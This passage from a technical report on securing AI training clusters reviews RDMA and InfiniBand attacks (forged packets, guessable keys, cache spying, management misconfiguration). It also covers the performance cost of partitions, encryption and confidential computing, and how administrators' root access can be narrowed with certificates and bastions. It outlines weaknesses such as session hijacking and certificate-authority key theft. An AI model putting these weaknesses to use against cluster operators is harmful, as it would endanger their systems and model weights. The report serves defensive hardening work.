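Before submitting their paper, Taranov and colleagues reported the flaws to Mellanox, Broadcom, Intel and the group that maintains the NVMe standard. They describe a response only to the last attack. Some manufacturers pointed to a Linux feature that limits each user's share of a card's resources, but few administrators knew about it. The manufacturers do not seem to have published a response to *ReDMArk*. About six months after *ReDMArk* appeared, Taranov and colleagues reported that all five Mellanox and Broadcom models they tested, 31 cards in total, assigned connection numbers in a predictable order.

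### Tenants who share a network card

Partitions control which machines can exchange packets. They do not divide the memory and processors inside a card that several tenants use at once.

Tsai, Payer and Zhang demonstrated one consequence in *Pythia* (2019). They worked out how a Mellanox ConnectX-4 card organises its cache, then timed their own RDMA requests to predict whether a victim had recently accessed a particular piece of data. The attack reveals which data someone uses but not what it contains, so it is a slow and indirect way to learn about a training run.

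*Noisy Neighbor* (2025) describes how one tenant in a container cloud can slow down others by exhausting a card's internal memory and processing units. It presents a design for dividing these resources in hardware but leaves the full implementation to future work.

*MTRDMA* (2026) sets quotas in software instead, mainly in a library that each tenant's programs use. The library runs with the tenant's own privileges, so the tenant can bypass it. A cap in the Linux kernel limits the total that the tenant can take even then. A regular comparison with the kernel's records found tampering in about one second, but a tenant can tamper again after each correction. A tenant with root could presumably remove the kernel's cap too.

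A cloud that rents out whole servers avoids most of this, because each tenant has its own cards. Shared storage is the exception, because many tenants' requests arrive at the same card. In the ReDMArk experiments, as Xing and colleagues describe them, one or two machines could cut other clients' read speed to between an eighth and a tenth of normal.

### Protocol, product and configuration

Taranov and Rothenberger list ten vulnerabilities with the code they released for ReDMArk. These and the later findings fall into three groups, which differ in who can fix them.

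**Flaws in the protocol** affect every product that follows the standard. RDMA packets carry their keys unencrypted, omit the sender's connection number, and have a sequence number short enough to guess. Schmitt and colleagues say InfiniBand's designers left out encryption because it takes computing power and adds delay. Fixing these flaws requires changing the standard or adding another layer of protection around it.

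**Flaws in products** come from how a manufacturer or programmer applied the standard. Examples include predictable connection numbers and memory keys, and connection software that accepts a disconnect request from any sender. An update could fix many of these flaws, but others, such as memory shared between tenants inside a card, may need new hardware.

Operators are responsible for fixing unsafe configurations, such as leaving every node a full member of the default partition, or using one management key for the whole network or none at all. Schmitt and colleagues found that standard diagnostic tools could affect an entire InfiniBand fabric from any node. One of these tools could change traffic priorities so that selected traffic was rarely sent.

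The table shows which controls would close each weakness. Most entries are judgements based on how the controls work, because the researchers tested few of these combinations. The DPU column assumes that the DPU controls the training fabric's cards and that the server cannot change the DPU's rules.

| Weakness | Group | Partitions | Per-port management keys | DPU | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
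| Keys and data cross the network unencrypted | Protocol | No | No | Only if it encrypts | Yes |
| Forged packets from another machine | Protocol and product | Only between partitions | Should block borrowed InfiniBand addresses | Yes, if it checks sender addresses | Yes, unless the attacker has the key |
| Forged packets from another user of the same card | Protocol and product | No | No | Yes for storage, if the DPU makes the connection | Not with IPsec |
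| False disconnect requests | Product | Only between partitions | Not tested | Not tested | Not with IPsec |
| Overload or spying through a shared card | Product | No | No | Not by itself | No |
| Full membership of the default partition | Configuration | Yes, after a change to limited membership | No | Yes, if its rules block the traffic | Hides data but leaves nodes reachable |
| No management key, or one for the whole network | Configuration | No | Yes | Yes, if it blocks management packets | No |

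Encryption fixes the most serious protocol flaws, but IPsec has two limitations. It uses the same keys for everyone who shares a network card, so a forged packet from another local user looks genuine, and it is unavailable on native InfiniBand. A separate key for each connection would help, provided the card stops one user from sending with another's key.

Xing and colleagues propose Bedrock, a system that puts the checks in the switches. It records where in the network each RDMA connection should come from and drops packets that arrive from elsewhere. It requires no changes to network cards or applications and doesn't slow traffic. However, it protects only RoCE networks, requires programmable switches and assumes they are not compromised. Taranov and colleagues acknowledge that a system like this could stop their forged packets, but not false congestion notices or attacks that exhaust a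 server's connections.

### NVIDIA's hardening guidance

NVIDIA argues that InfiniBand hardware enforces its keys even against root. The published experiments above do not contradict this for partitions, since none shows an attacker crossing a correctly configured partition, but none seems to have tested whether one could.

The argument depends on settings that the operator has to change. NVIDIA states that a misconfigured server cannot bypass a partition, and also that the guarantees of its Infra Controller rest on a properly hardened subnet manager. NVIDIA's guidelines for hardening begin with partitions, because by default its management software makes nodes full members of the default partition. They tell operators to:

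- make every compute node a limited member of the default partition
- give each port its own random management key
- turn on further keys for vendor tools, congestion settings and other management traffic
- replace all these keys every 24 hours, or as often as every 10 minutes
- list the devices that may act as subnet manager, and protect the handover between them with a secret key.

The guidelines add several measures as "defense in depth", including a list of the network's expected connections and a block on subnet-management packets from ordinary servers.

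Oracle's experience suggests that these additional measures are essential where tenants have root, because they can then change their cards' hardware identifiers. The block on management packets also needs more care than NVIDIA's short instructions imply. The same tool turns it on and off, so an intruder with root may be able to turn it off unless the operator locks the setting, as Oracle does.

These settings probably defeat the published attacks between tenants on InfiniBand, because a forged packet would carry the wrong partition key for its destination and the management keys should prevent a server from taking another's address. They protect much less within a partition, where the attacker and the victim are supposed to communicate. A training run that fills the cluster usually has one partition, so an intruder with root on one node could still try to forge packets to any other node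 in the run.

### How often the settings are correct

There seems to be no public survey of how operators configure their InfiniBand or RoCE fabrics, and outsiders would find it difficult to conduct one. ESET could scan the internet for Kobalos, but a training fabric is not normally reachable from the internet, so only the operator can inspect its settings.

Indirect evidence suggests that unsafe settings are common. NVIDIA admits that operators underuse InfiniBand's security features, and Oracle says that most of them share one management key across the network. Most operators also have less time and expertise to spend on this than Oracle, which needed its supplier's help. The default partition is a particular concern because jobs run normally with the unsafe setting and nothing prompts anyone to change it.

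The closest thing to a survey, by Xing and colleagues, covers programs rather than fabrics. It examined 13 publicly available RDMA systems and found that none used memory windows, a standard feature that limits access to a single connection. Rothenberger and colleagues had already found that many open-source programs place all their connections in one protection domain, so a key guessed for one connection may work on another. The developers of these programs did not use protections that were already available, and cluster operators may well do the same.

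NVIDIA's new tools should help. Its security profiles apply the main settings automatically, and its controller raises an alert if a server it manages is a full member of the default partition. But older clusters that operators set up by hand will keep their old settings until someone reviews them.

Operators may have felt little pressure to do so because attacking the fabric has required rare skills. Schmitt and colleagues noted that few, if any, tools for attacking Ethernet networks work directly on InfiniBand. That lack of tools is less reassuring now that AI models can study a network's protocols and build their own, as OpenAI's models did in the UK AI Security Institute's test.

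An operator can find out whether its own fabric is safe by giving a test team root on one compute node and asking them to try to reach a node in another partition, including through the default partition, and to change a setting on a switch. Oracle ran laboratory tests of its controls before offering InfiniBand to customers. If Oracle or another large cloud company published the results of such tests, they would be the first direct evidence on whether a well-configured partition stops an attacker with root.

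## What segmentation and encryption cost a training job

Operators may leave a protection off if they expect it to slow training, and experts disagree about how much it would. Yang Guo of NIST has said that efficient encryption and zone-based designs can make supercomputers more secure without hurting performance, according to GovCIO Media's *AWS Summit*. Haddock (2025), writing for the security contractor SealingTech, is more pessimistic in *Challenges and Tradeoffs of Zero Trust Architecture in High Performance Computing*. Haddock summarises a study in which Tyson Macaulay and Daksha Bhasker interviewed supercomputer owners and other experts. They concluded that continuous checks on running programs would greatly reduce performance, and that managing the keys to encrypt traffic between all processes would be expensive. Neither Guo's remark nor Haddock's summary includes measurements.

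Part of the disagreement comes from treating several costs as one. A protection can cost an operator in five ways:

- **Lost bandwidth.** Encryption adds bytes to each packet, and slow encryption hardware limits the data rate.
- **Added delay.** Each message takes longer to start, whatever its size.
- **Processor time.** Encryption in software occupies processor cores that the job could use.
- **Idle machines.** Partitions can stop the scheduler from giving free machines to a waiting job.
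- **Staff time.** Engineers have to configure the protection, manage its keys and find out why a job has slowed down.

### A formula for lost bandwidth and delay

Suppose a training step takes time T, and the accelerators spend a fraction f of it waiting on communication. A protection then cuts the usable bandwidth by a fraction b. The same data takes 1/(1 − b) times as long to send, so the waiting time grows from fT to fT/(1 − b). Dividing the increase by T gives:

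relative increase in step time = f × b/(1 − b)

If f is 0.2 and b is 0.1, the step lengthens by 2.2%. If f is 0.5 and b is 0.3, it lengthens by 21%. On a 4,096-GPU run that would have taken 30 days, the first case adds about 66,000 GPU-hours and the second about 630,000.

| Share of step spent waiting (f) | 10% of bandwidth lost | 30% lost | 80% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 20% |
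| 20% | 2.2% | 8.6% | 80% |
| 50% | 5.6% | 21% | 200% |

Transfer time rises steeply as the share of bandwidth lost grows. An operator can usually tolerate losing 10% of the bandwidth, but losing 80% makes every transfer take five times as long.

Added delay needs a second term in the estimate. *FSMoE* (2025), which describes a training system for mixture-of-experts models, treats the time for an all-to-all exchange as a fixed start-up time plus a time for each byte sent. Lost bandwidth increases the time per byte, while added delay increases the start-up time. If the accelerators wait for k exchanges in each step, and each exchange takes d seconds longer to start, the step takes k × d seconds longer. With 1,000 exchanges and a delay of 15 microseconds, the step takes 15 milliseconds longer, which would add 0.1% to a 15-second step but 15% to a 100-millisecond step.

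### When hidden communication becomes visible

It is easy to underestimate f. Engineers overlap communication with computation, so a measurement of an unprotected job may show the accelerators hardly waiting. Once a protection slows the communication, the communication may take longer than the computation it overlaps, leaving the accelerators to wait.

*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (NVIDIA, 2026) reports communication times for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 685 billion weights. Without optimisation, all-to-all exchanges can take up to 60% of training time. Better communication software reduced this to between 30% and 40%. NVIDIA's engineers then overlapped 93% of the remaining communication with computation, which cut the time spent waiting for communication to below 5% of training time on H100 GPUs.

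Suppose a step without overlap would take 100 seconds, 35 of them for communication. Hiding 93% of the communication leaves about 2.5 seconds visible, so the step takes 67.5 seconds and f is 3.6%. If the operator then turns on encryption that cuts bandwidth by 30%, communication takes 50 seconds instead of 35.

If the computation can still hide 93% of the communication, the step lengthens by 1.6%, as the formula predicts. But if the computation was already hiding as much as it could, all 15 extra seconds add to the step, lengthening it by 22%. An engineer can find both limits by applying the formula first to only the visible communication and then to all of it.

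Overlapping communication with computation also uses processing power. In NVIDIA's tests, the communication software occupied 20 processing units on each GPU and made the large calculations about 20% less efficient. Slower communication would probably occupy those units for longer.

### Partitions and virtual networks

Partitions should slow a running job very little, because the hardware only has to compare one more number in each packet. *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (Friese, Eleliemy and colleagues, 2025) reports the best recent measurement, from a setup that gave each Kubernetes job its own virtual network on Slingshot, a supercomputer network that runs at up to 200 Gb/s. The network card's driver checks a job's permission once, when a program sets up its RDMA connection, and the switches keep the networks apart after that.

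Friese and colleagues ran standard tests of bandwidth and delay between two servers. They compared the results with those from jobs that shared one open virtual network and from programs that ran outside Kubernetes. The differences stayed within 1%, which they attribute to ordinary variation between runs. Jobs took a median of 3.5% longer to start when submissions rose gradually and 1.6% longer when 500 jobs arrived at once. The European Commission funded the work, and two of the four authors work for HPE, which makes Slingshot.

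The test mainly measures the cost of managing a separate network for each job. The switches also had an identifier to check on the shared network, so both results probably include the cost of that check. With two servers, the test cannot reveal problems that appear only when thousands of ports change at once.

On Ethernet, VXLAN's outer header typically adds 50 bytes to each packet, which uses about 1.2% of the bandwidth with 4,096-byte packets. If a job spends a fifth of each training step waiting on the network, this lengthens the step by about 0.2%.

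### Machines that wait behind a boundary

Partitions can waste far more computing time before a job starts. A large job usually needs whole servers, so small jobs can block it by occupying parts of many servers. *COMPASS-ABS* (2026) analyses this problem, called fragmentation. Suppose small jobs use 320 GPUs in a cluster of 100 servers with eight GPUs each. If the scheduler packs these jobs tightly, they fill 40 servers and leave 60 empty. If it spreads them over 60 servers, only 40 are empty, and a job that needs 50 servers (400 GPUs) has to wait even though 480 GPUs are free.

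Security rules can make fragmentation worse. MIT Lincoln Laboratory keeps users apart by allocating whole nodes. Under this policy, a one-GPU job on an eight-GPU server makes the other seven GPUs unavailable to other users. Permanent partitions have a similar effect. If the operator divides a 100-server cluster equally between two teams, neither team can run a 60-server job or use the other's idle servers.

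Clusters already waste much of their capacity without such rules. *Reducing Fragmentation and Starvation in GPU Clusters through Dynamic Multi-Objective Scheduling* (2025) cites average utilisation of about 50% in real clusters and attributes it largely to fragmentation, varied workloads and inflexible scheduling. In its simulation of 1,000 jobs on 64 GPUs, simple schedulers kept between 45% and 67% of the GPUs busy, and up to 156 jobs waited for more than half an hour. A scheduler that chose jobs to fit the gaps reached 76%. The simulation did not include security partitions, but it shows how much utilisation depends on the scheduler's freedom to place jobs.

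Suppose a company reserves a quarter of its 4,096 GPUs for sensitive work, and half of the reserved GPUs are idle on average. The company loses the use of 512 GPUs, or 12.5% of the cluster. That is far more than the 2.2% in the first example above, although no individual job runs slower.

The operator can avoid most of this loss by creating partitions when jobs start and removing them afterwards. NVIDIA's controller checks its InfiniBand partitions every 60 seconds by default, so a server might wait about a minute for its settings. That wait would add 10% to a ten-minute job but only 0.002% to a month-long one. Changing NVLink partitions, however, interrupts running jobs.

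Some operators isolate jobs for speed as well as security. *Isolated Scheduling for Distributed Training Tasks in GPU Clusters* (2023) proposes giving each job its own slice of the network's links so that jobs do not compete for bandwidth. A job may then have to wait for a suitable slice even when enough GPUs are free. The design adds optical switches that can rearrange the links to reduce these waits. Partition keys do not reserve links, so they neither provide this speedup nor cause this delay.

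### Encryption in software and in network hardware

Encryption adds little overhead when the network card has suitable hardware. Heer and colleagues added AES encryption to a 100 Gb/s RDMA card built from programmable hardware. The card still ran at the expected speed, and encryption added 25 nanoseconds of delay, which would total 25 microseconds over a thousand exchanges.

They also encrypted the same kind of traffic with software on a 16-core server processor. Even with very large transfers, the software reached only about 3,600 MB per second, or 29 Gb/s. Losing 71% of the bandwidth would lengthen a training step by about 49% if a fifth of the step was spent waiting for the network. However, part of the slowdown came from the way the card signalled the processor to start, so the result overstates how much the encryption itself slows traffic.

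Newer processors encrypt much faster. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) puts the limit for a single core at 13.9 GB per second, almost four times what Heer and colleagues got from 16 cores. A 400 Gb/s link carries 50 GB per second in each direction, so a server with eight such links would need about 58 cores to encrypt and decrypt all its traffic. It would also have to move the data from the GPUs to the processor and back, which RDMA is meant to avoid.

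IPsec throughput on network cards varies widely. In academic tests of NVIDIA's BlueField-2, an older 100 Gb/s card, one set-up carried nearly 86 Gb/s of encrypted RoCE traffic, while an encrypted tunnel in another carried only about 16 Gb/s. With f at 0.2, the first would lengthen a step by 3.3% and the second would double it. NVIDIA's *Networking DOCA SDK Documentation* warns that bandwidth may be limited on the BlueField-2 and the ConnectX-6 Dx when total traffic is 100 Gb/s or more and much of it is encrypted.

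Newer cards can also perform poorly if engineers misconfigure them. In *IPSec RDMA using Bluefield-3*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user with two servers reported very poor performance after turning on hardware encryption, and the packets were still unencrypted. In *RDMA Encryption on BlueField-3*, another user reported the same two problems after following the advice in that thread. These reports are weak evidence of how a correctly configured card performs, but they suggest that an operator should inspect the packets to confirm they are encrypted before comparing speeds.

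MACsec has a smaller and more predictable overhead. Extreme Networks, which makes switches with MACsec, says its hardware encrypts at full link speed with low delay, apart from some throughput lost to extra headers. MACsec typically adds up to 32 bytes per packet. Those 32 bytes take up 0.8% of the bandwidth with 4,096-byte packets, but 11% with 256-byte packets.

Switches without dedicated encryption hardware encrypt traffic poorly. The prototype in *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* ran AES on a programmable switch and reached at most 1.9 Gb/s, with 128-byte packets. It lost more packets at 256 bytes and could not encrypt 384-byte packets.

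There seem to be no published measurements of a training job that uses Ultra Ethernet's security layer, or PSP with RDMA. Semiconductor Engineering lists full speed, minimal delay, and reasonable chip area and power use as goals for such protocols. According to *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations*, Ultra Ethernet encrypts the headers that control delivery as well as the data, so even small control messages should need some encryption work. If the network card encrypts as quickly as Heer and colleagues' prototype, the overhead should be close to that of the extra headers, though this extrapolates from one card to a whole cluster.

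### Confidential computing in training

Confidential computing adds much more overhead because it changes how the processor and the GPUs work together and also encrypts the links between them. Three studies have measured or emulated its effect on training with several GPUs.

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, trained models on one server with eight B200 GPUs, first with confidential mode on and then with it off. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, made similar comparisons on one server with eight H200 GPUs and another with eight B300s. Their company, Tinfoil, runs its customers' models in confidential mode. Verma and Drean report lost throughput, which the table converts to increases in step time so that readers can compare the two studies.

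The third study is *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), by Lee, Wang and colleagues from the University of Southern California. They could not get drivers for confidential training on several GPUs, so they wrote their own encryption programs to imitate it.

| Study | Hardware | Workload | Effect on step time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | Dense model, 41 billion weights, 16-bit | 13% longer |
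| | | The same model, 8-bit | 24% longer |
| | | Mixture-of-experts model, 43 billion weights | 11% longer |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 | Gemma 4 31B, all weights trained | 22% longer |
| | | Gemma 4 31B, small added part trained | 48% longer |
| | 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights trained | 27% longer |
| | | Llama 3.3 70B, small added part trained | 42% longer |
| Lee and colleagues | 4 H100, emulated encryption | Average of six older models | 8.7 times as long |
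| | | GPT2-XL, default settings | 41.6 times as long |
| | | GPT2-XL, larger transfers | 3.0 times as long |

The first two studies are better evidence of how much confidential computing would slow an operator's jobs today, since they used NVIDIA's real confidential mode. Both companies would benefit from showing that it has little overhead, which makes the slowdowns they found more credible. However, Verma and Drean made only one run in each mode, which can be misleading. An early test by Asad and Grunseid showed a 16% loss on a workload that really lost 2%, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state, so they began restarting the machine between runs.

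NVIDIA's headline figure of 98% of normal performance comes from its own inference tests on B300 GPUs, in which throughput fell by between 1% and 7.5%. The figure is weak evidence of how training would perform, because GPUs exchange far more data during training.

Confidential mode has almost no effect on calculations inside the GPU and reserves only 700 MB of a B200's roughly 183 GB of memory. It adds delay when the processor sends the GPU a command or when GPUs communicate. Asad and Grunseid found that submitting a command took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5, and that the extra time rose from 12 to about 31 microseconds when eight GPUs worked together.

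The paper attributes the whole training slowdown to encrypted communication between GPUs. It reports all-reduce bandwidth of 156 GB per second with encryption and 185 without, a loss of 16%. According to the formula, this loss alone would lengthen the dense model's step by 13% only if the GPUs spent 71% of the step waiting on communication, so extra delay probably accounts for part of the slowdown.

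Their 8-bit result supports the same conclusion. Its larger slowdown more likely comes from the extra commands that 8-bit training needs to convert numbers, which *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* notes, because confidential mode makes each command slower. Asad and Grunseid instead argue that 8-bit arithmetic shortens the step, so communication takes up more of it. But without encryption, their 8-bit step took 14.5 seconds, longer than the 13.95 seconds for their 16-bit step.

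Verma and Drean also found that delay matters more than link encryption. Every exchange between GPUs took 10 to 15 microseconds longer on the B300 server, which encrypts NVLink, and 9 to 13 microseconds longer on the H200 server, which does not. They conclude that most of the delay comes from preparing each exchange in the GPU's secure firmware. This also explains why training a small added part of a model slows down more than training all the weights. Each step involves less calculation but many of the same commands and exchanges.

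These results weaken one objection to the SL5 draft, which would require accelerators to encrypt their links. The encryption itself may add little overhead, and a future accelerator might avoid much of the delay that today's confidential mode adds.

### Why training across several servers could cost more

Both vendors tested one server at a time, but a large training run uses hundreds or thousands. Asad and Grunseid explain that network cards cannot read GPU memory in the confidential mode they tested, so data for another server has to pass through the processor, which encrypts it at about 10 GB per second for each GPU.

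A 400 Gb/s link can carry 50 GB per second, so the GPU loses at least 80% of its bandwidth for traffic to other servers. With f at 0.2, the formula gives a step that is 80% longer. The 280 GB of traffic in the earlier all-reduce example would take 28 seconds instead of 5.6. These figures are extrapolations, because Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers. The data might move even more slowly because it passes through a processor at both ends.

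Devices that support TDISP should remove this detour. Without them, confidential training across many servers is likely to be impractical, though the overhead within one server is often acceptable.

### All-reduce and all-to-all

A ring all-reduce among 1,024 accelerators takes 2,046 rounds, so an extra 10 microseconds per round adds about 20 milliseconds. That is only 0.4% of the 5.6 seconds it takes to all-reduce the full 140 GB gradient, so lost bandwidth matters much more. Small all-reduces within a model's layers are more sensitive to delay. If one occurs every 1.5 milliseconds, as in Avesani and colleagues' example, an extra 15 microseconds each time adds 1%.

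Delay can dominate if each transfer has a high fixed overhead, as it did in Lee and colleagues' emulation. Each GPU encrypts once and decrypts once per round, so with N GPUs and k all-reduces in a step, it performs 4k(N − 1) of these operations. GPT2-XL has 142 all-reduces per step, so each of four GPUs performs 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations.

Two results from Lee and colleagues show that the encryption overhead of each transfer was mostly fixed, regardless of its size. Going from two GPUs to four tripled the overhead, although each GPU sent only 50% more data. Making each transfer about ten times larger raised its overhead by only 60%. The team therefore grouped the gradients into 9 larger transfers per step instead of 145, which cut the GPT2-XL slowdown from 41.6 times to 3.0 times. However, larger transfers start later, so less computation remains to overlap with them.

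An all-to-all exchange divides the data into more, smaller messages as the group grows. Suppose each accelerator sends 200 MB over a link that carries 50 GB per second. In a group of 64, each message is about 3 MB and takes 62 microseconds. In a group of 1,024, each is about 0.2 MB and takes 4 microseconds. An extra 10 microseconds per message would add 16% to the exchange time in the smaller group and more than triple it in the larger one. This is a worst case because it assumes the card handles messages one at a time, whereas real cards handle many at once.

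Measurements on small groups do not yet show that encryption slows all-to-all more than all-reduce. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption increased the time for a very small write between GPUs from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. But with larger messages, it reduced all-to-all bandwidth by 13% and all-reduce bandwidth by 16%. (They report 10% for both, which does not match the bandwidths they list.) Their mixture-of-experts model also slowed slightly less than their dense one.

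A fixed delay increases transfer time by a larger percentage on faster links. In NVIDIA's unencrypted tests, sending tokens to experts on 64 GPUs took 9.2 milliseconds on H100s, where the traffic crossed between servers, and 0.93 milliseconds on GB200s, where NVLink connected all 64. A 15-microsecond delay would add 0.2% to the H100 time and 1.6% to the GB200 time.

Averages can also understate the slowdown, because an exchange ends only when its slowest transfer does. *MixNet* (2025) examined a production run of the Mixtral 8×7B model on 128 GPUs and found that a few pairs of GPUs carried much of the all-to-all traffic. An encryption engine that keeps up with the average load could still fall behind on the busiest pair and delay every GPU in the exchange.

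### Staff time

No study seems to have measured how many hours engineers spend on these protections, but performance tests give some idea of the work. On a single B200 running unmodified software, confidential mode reduced a small model's inference throughput by 34% to 39%. With patched software, a larger model typically lost about 1%. An operator therefore gives up either computing time or the time of engineers who can find and apply such patches.

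Confidential mode also makes slowdowns harder to diagnose. It disables detailed GPU profiling and some timing functions, because an attacker could use them to learn about protected data. Engineers rely on these tools to find out which part of a training step is slow.

Haddock also counts the cost of staff, procedures and licences for managing keys, and warns that false alarms from automated security tools could interrupt jobs. A company with one large cluster can spread the fixed part of this work over many GPUs, so staff time is probably a bigger obstacle for small operators.

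### From eight accelerators to thousands

Published tests of protected training stop at eight GPUs, while the largest jobs use more than 100,000.

| Cost | Largest published test | What remains an extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual network for each job | 2 servers (Friese and colleagues) | Setting up and changing thousands of ports |
| Encryption in a network card | Individual cards and links (Heer and colleagues) | Any effect on a full training job |
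| Confidential training | 8 GPUs in one server (Asad and Grunseid; Verma and Drean) | All traffic between servers |
| Idle machines | Simulation of 64 GPUs, without security partitions (*Reducing Fragmentation and Starvation in GPU Clusters through Dynamic Multi-Objective Scheduling*) | Losses caused by security rules |

Cloud companies such as Oracle rent out partitioned clusters for training, so partitions evidently do not make large jobs impractical. But no one seems to have published a comparison of the same job with and without protection on thousands of accelerators.

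Results from small tests may not hold at larger scale, even without encryption. *X-MoE* (2025) measured unencrypted all-to-all exchanges on the Frontier supercomputer with 8 to 1,024 GPUs. The exchange time was fairly stable between 32 and 256 GPUs, then rose sharply. With 512 and 1,024 GPUs, individual exchanges often took more than half a second. The researchers suspect congestion from other jobs, because a rack holds at most 256 GPUs and larger groups have to communicate between racks. They therefore limited their expert groups to 256 GPUs.

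Encryption could add to these rare delays, for instance when a card replaces a key. Suppose each accelerator has a one-in-100,000 chance of a long delay during an exchange. With eight accelerators, about one exchange in 12,500 would be slow, and a short test would probably miss it. With 1,024 accelerators, about one in 98 would be slow, and with 100,000, 63% would be.

Newer hardware may change the other figures too. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks extend confidential computing from eight GPUs to 72, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises performance comparable to that of unencrypted models. According to VentureBeat, each Rubin GPU has 3.6 TB per second of NVLink bandwidth, twice as much as a GB300. The encryption hardware must therefore work twice as fast to keep the percentage loss the same, and any fixed delay will take up a larger share of each exchange.

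## Whether administrators can be held to narrow, temporary access

Every control described so far has an administrator who can change it. Whoever runs the subnet manager can merge two partitions, and whoever runs the scheduler can start programs under any user's name. *3rd High-Performance Computing Security Workshop* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2023) records a warning from supercomputer specialists that a disgruntled insider with access to every part of a system could do extensive and lasting damage across many projects. An intruder with that insider's credentials could do the same.

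Careful hiring reduces the danger, but Reuther and Prout (2024), in *HPC Security*, argue that operators can no longer rely on it alone. Their examples are Edward Snowden, Harold Martin and Reality Winner, who all passed US government vetting and then took classified material. A further safeguard is just-in-time access, under which administrators have no special rights by default. They are given rights for a stated task and lose them automatically soon afterwards.

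### One repair under a strict scheme

Suppose a cluster has 512 servers with eight GPUs each, and the network card in server 217 keeps failing. An administrator needs root access on that server to reload the card's driver.

1. **Request.** The administrator asks for root on server 217 for one hour and gives the reason.
2. **Approval.** A colleague checks that the monitoring system shows a fault on that server, then approves the request.
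3. **Certificate.** The administrator logs in with a hardware key. A certificate authority signs the administrator's public SSH key together with an account name, a serial number, the bastion's address and an expiry time one hour away.
4. **Bastion.** The administrator connects to the bastion, which confirms the approval and opens a connection to server 217 only.
5. **Repair.** The administrator reloads the driver while the bastion records the commands and their output.
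6. **Expiry.** After an hour the certificate stops working and the bastion closes the session. An automated check compares the server's settings with the approved ones before the scheduler uses it again.

Servers that accept SSH certificates do not need a list of administrators. *Conch-quering Federated Cloud SSH!* (Favaro-Bedford, 2025) explains how this works with Conch, the certificate authority that the Isambard-AI team developed. Each server stores the authority's public key and uses it to verify the signature on an administrator's certificate. The server also checks the certificate's expiry time and account name, and the administrator's computer proves that it holds the matching private key. In a cluster of 512 servers, the operator can limit a certificate to server 217 by using a name such as "root-217", which the other 511 servers would reject.

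| Step | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Use of root without a stated reason | A false reason |
| Approval | One person acting alone | A colleague who colludes or approves without checking |
| Certificate | Use of a stolen key after an hour or on another server | Theft of a live session; a compromised certificate authority |
| Bastion | Direct connections from other machines | A compromised bastion |
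| Recording | Changes that nobody can trace | Damage before anyone reads the record |
| Expiry | Rights that people forget to remove | A hidden program installed during the hour |

Twenty administrators with permanent root accounts on all 512 servers hold about 90 million server-hours of root access a year (20 × 8,760 × 512). If each one needs root access only for four one-hour repairs a week, on one server at a time, the scheme cuts the total to roughly 4,160 server-hours, less than a twenty-thousandth as much.

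Temporary access protects well against someone who steals a key and tries it later, but much less against an intruder who already controls an administrator's laptop, because that intruder waits less than two days on average for the next repair.

### Theft of a live session

Because SSH checks identity only when a connection begins, an intruder on the administrator's laptop can wait for the administrator to connect and then send commands through the open connection. The intruder can also use an SSH feature that lets a second window reuse a connection without another login. A hardware key doesn't prevent this, because the administrator has already used it to log in. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) list session hijacking among the threats to a supercomputer's access zone.

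Operators can make it harder to hijack an administrator's session by giving administrators a separate computer with no email or web browsing. They can also require a new touch of the hardware key before a dangerous operation. The draft of NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025) expects normal re-authentication in the management zone. This limits how long a hijacked session lasts, though an intruder may need only a few seconds.

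An intruder might also trick the administrator into authorising a new session. Conch's companion program, Clifton, opens a login page or displays a QR code that leads to one. An intruder could start this login on another machine and send the link to an administrator. If the administrator logged in on the genuine page, the authority would sign the intruder's key. A bastion that accepts connections only from registered computers would still block the intruder.

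### A compromised bastion or certificate authority

A bastion can handle encrypted sessions in two ways, and each has a serious weakness.

A bastion host can decrypt the administrator's connection and open a new one to the server. The bastion can then record the session and block forbidden commands, but an intruder with root on the bastion can read every session and insert commands.

Alternatively, the bastion can pass the encrypted connection through without decrypting it. An intruder on the bastion can then cut off the session but cannot read or alter it. The bastion cannot record the session either, so the server under repair has to do the recording, and an administrator with root can turn it off. Sending each line immediately to a separate log server preserves everything recorded before then. A company more worried about its own staff has reason to prefer a bastion that decrypts, while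 one more worried about outside intruders may prefer one that does not.

A compromised certificate authority is worse, because someone with its private key can make a valid certificate for any account on any server that accepts the authority, without a request or an approval. Favaro-Bedford's installation instructions create this key without a passphrase and store it as a Kubernetes secret, so anyone with permission to read that secret can copy it. The instructions are for software still in development, and a company with valuable weights should protect the key better.

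A hardware security module, which signs data without revealing its key, would prevent an intruder from copying the certificate authority's key. An intruder who controlled the authority's software could still request signatures from the module, but only until someone noticed. The operator can look for forgeries by comparing the serial numbers in the servers' login records with the authority's list of certificates. A number missing from the list would indicate a forgery, although a careful forger could reuse a genuine one.

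After such a theft, the operator has to replace the authority's public key on all 512 servers. The configuration management system can do this in minutes, but it can also install an intruder's key everywhere. Its administrators therefore need at least as much supervision as those who run the certificate authority. Guo and colleagues note that sites often give fewer people access to the configuration system than to the rest of the management zone.

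### Permanent root accounts and shared keys

In an older arrangement, administrators log in directly as root, and each server keeps a list of the SSH keys it will accept. A key works until someone removes it from every list, which is why the credentials stolen in 2020 were so useful to intruders. If several people share a key, the log records that root changed a file but not which person did it.

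RAMCloud's *Cluster Security Policy*, written for a research cluster, tells administrators to avoid root logins for almost all purposes and instead log in under their own names and use sudo, a program that runs a command as root. Anyone who needs these rights joins an administrators' group instead of adding a key to root's list of keys. On the main server and the file server, only people able to take responsibility for rebuilding those machines may have root.

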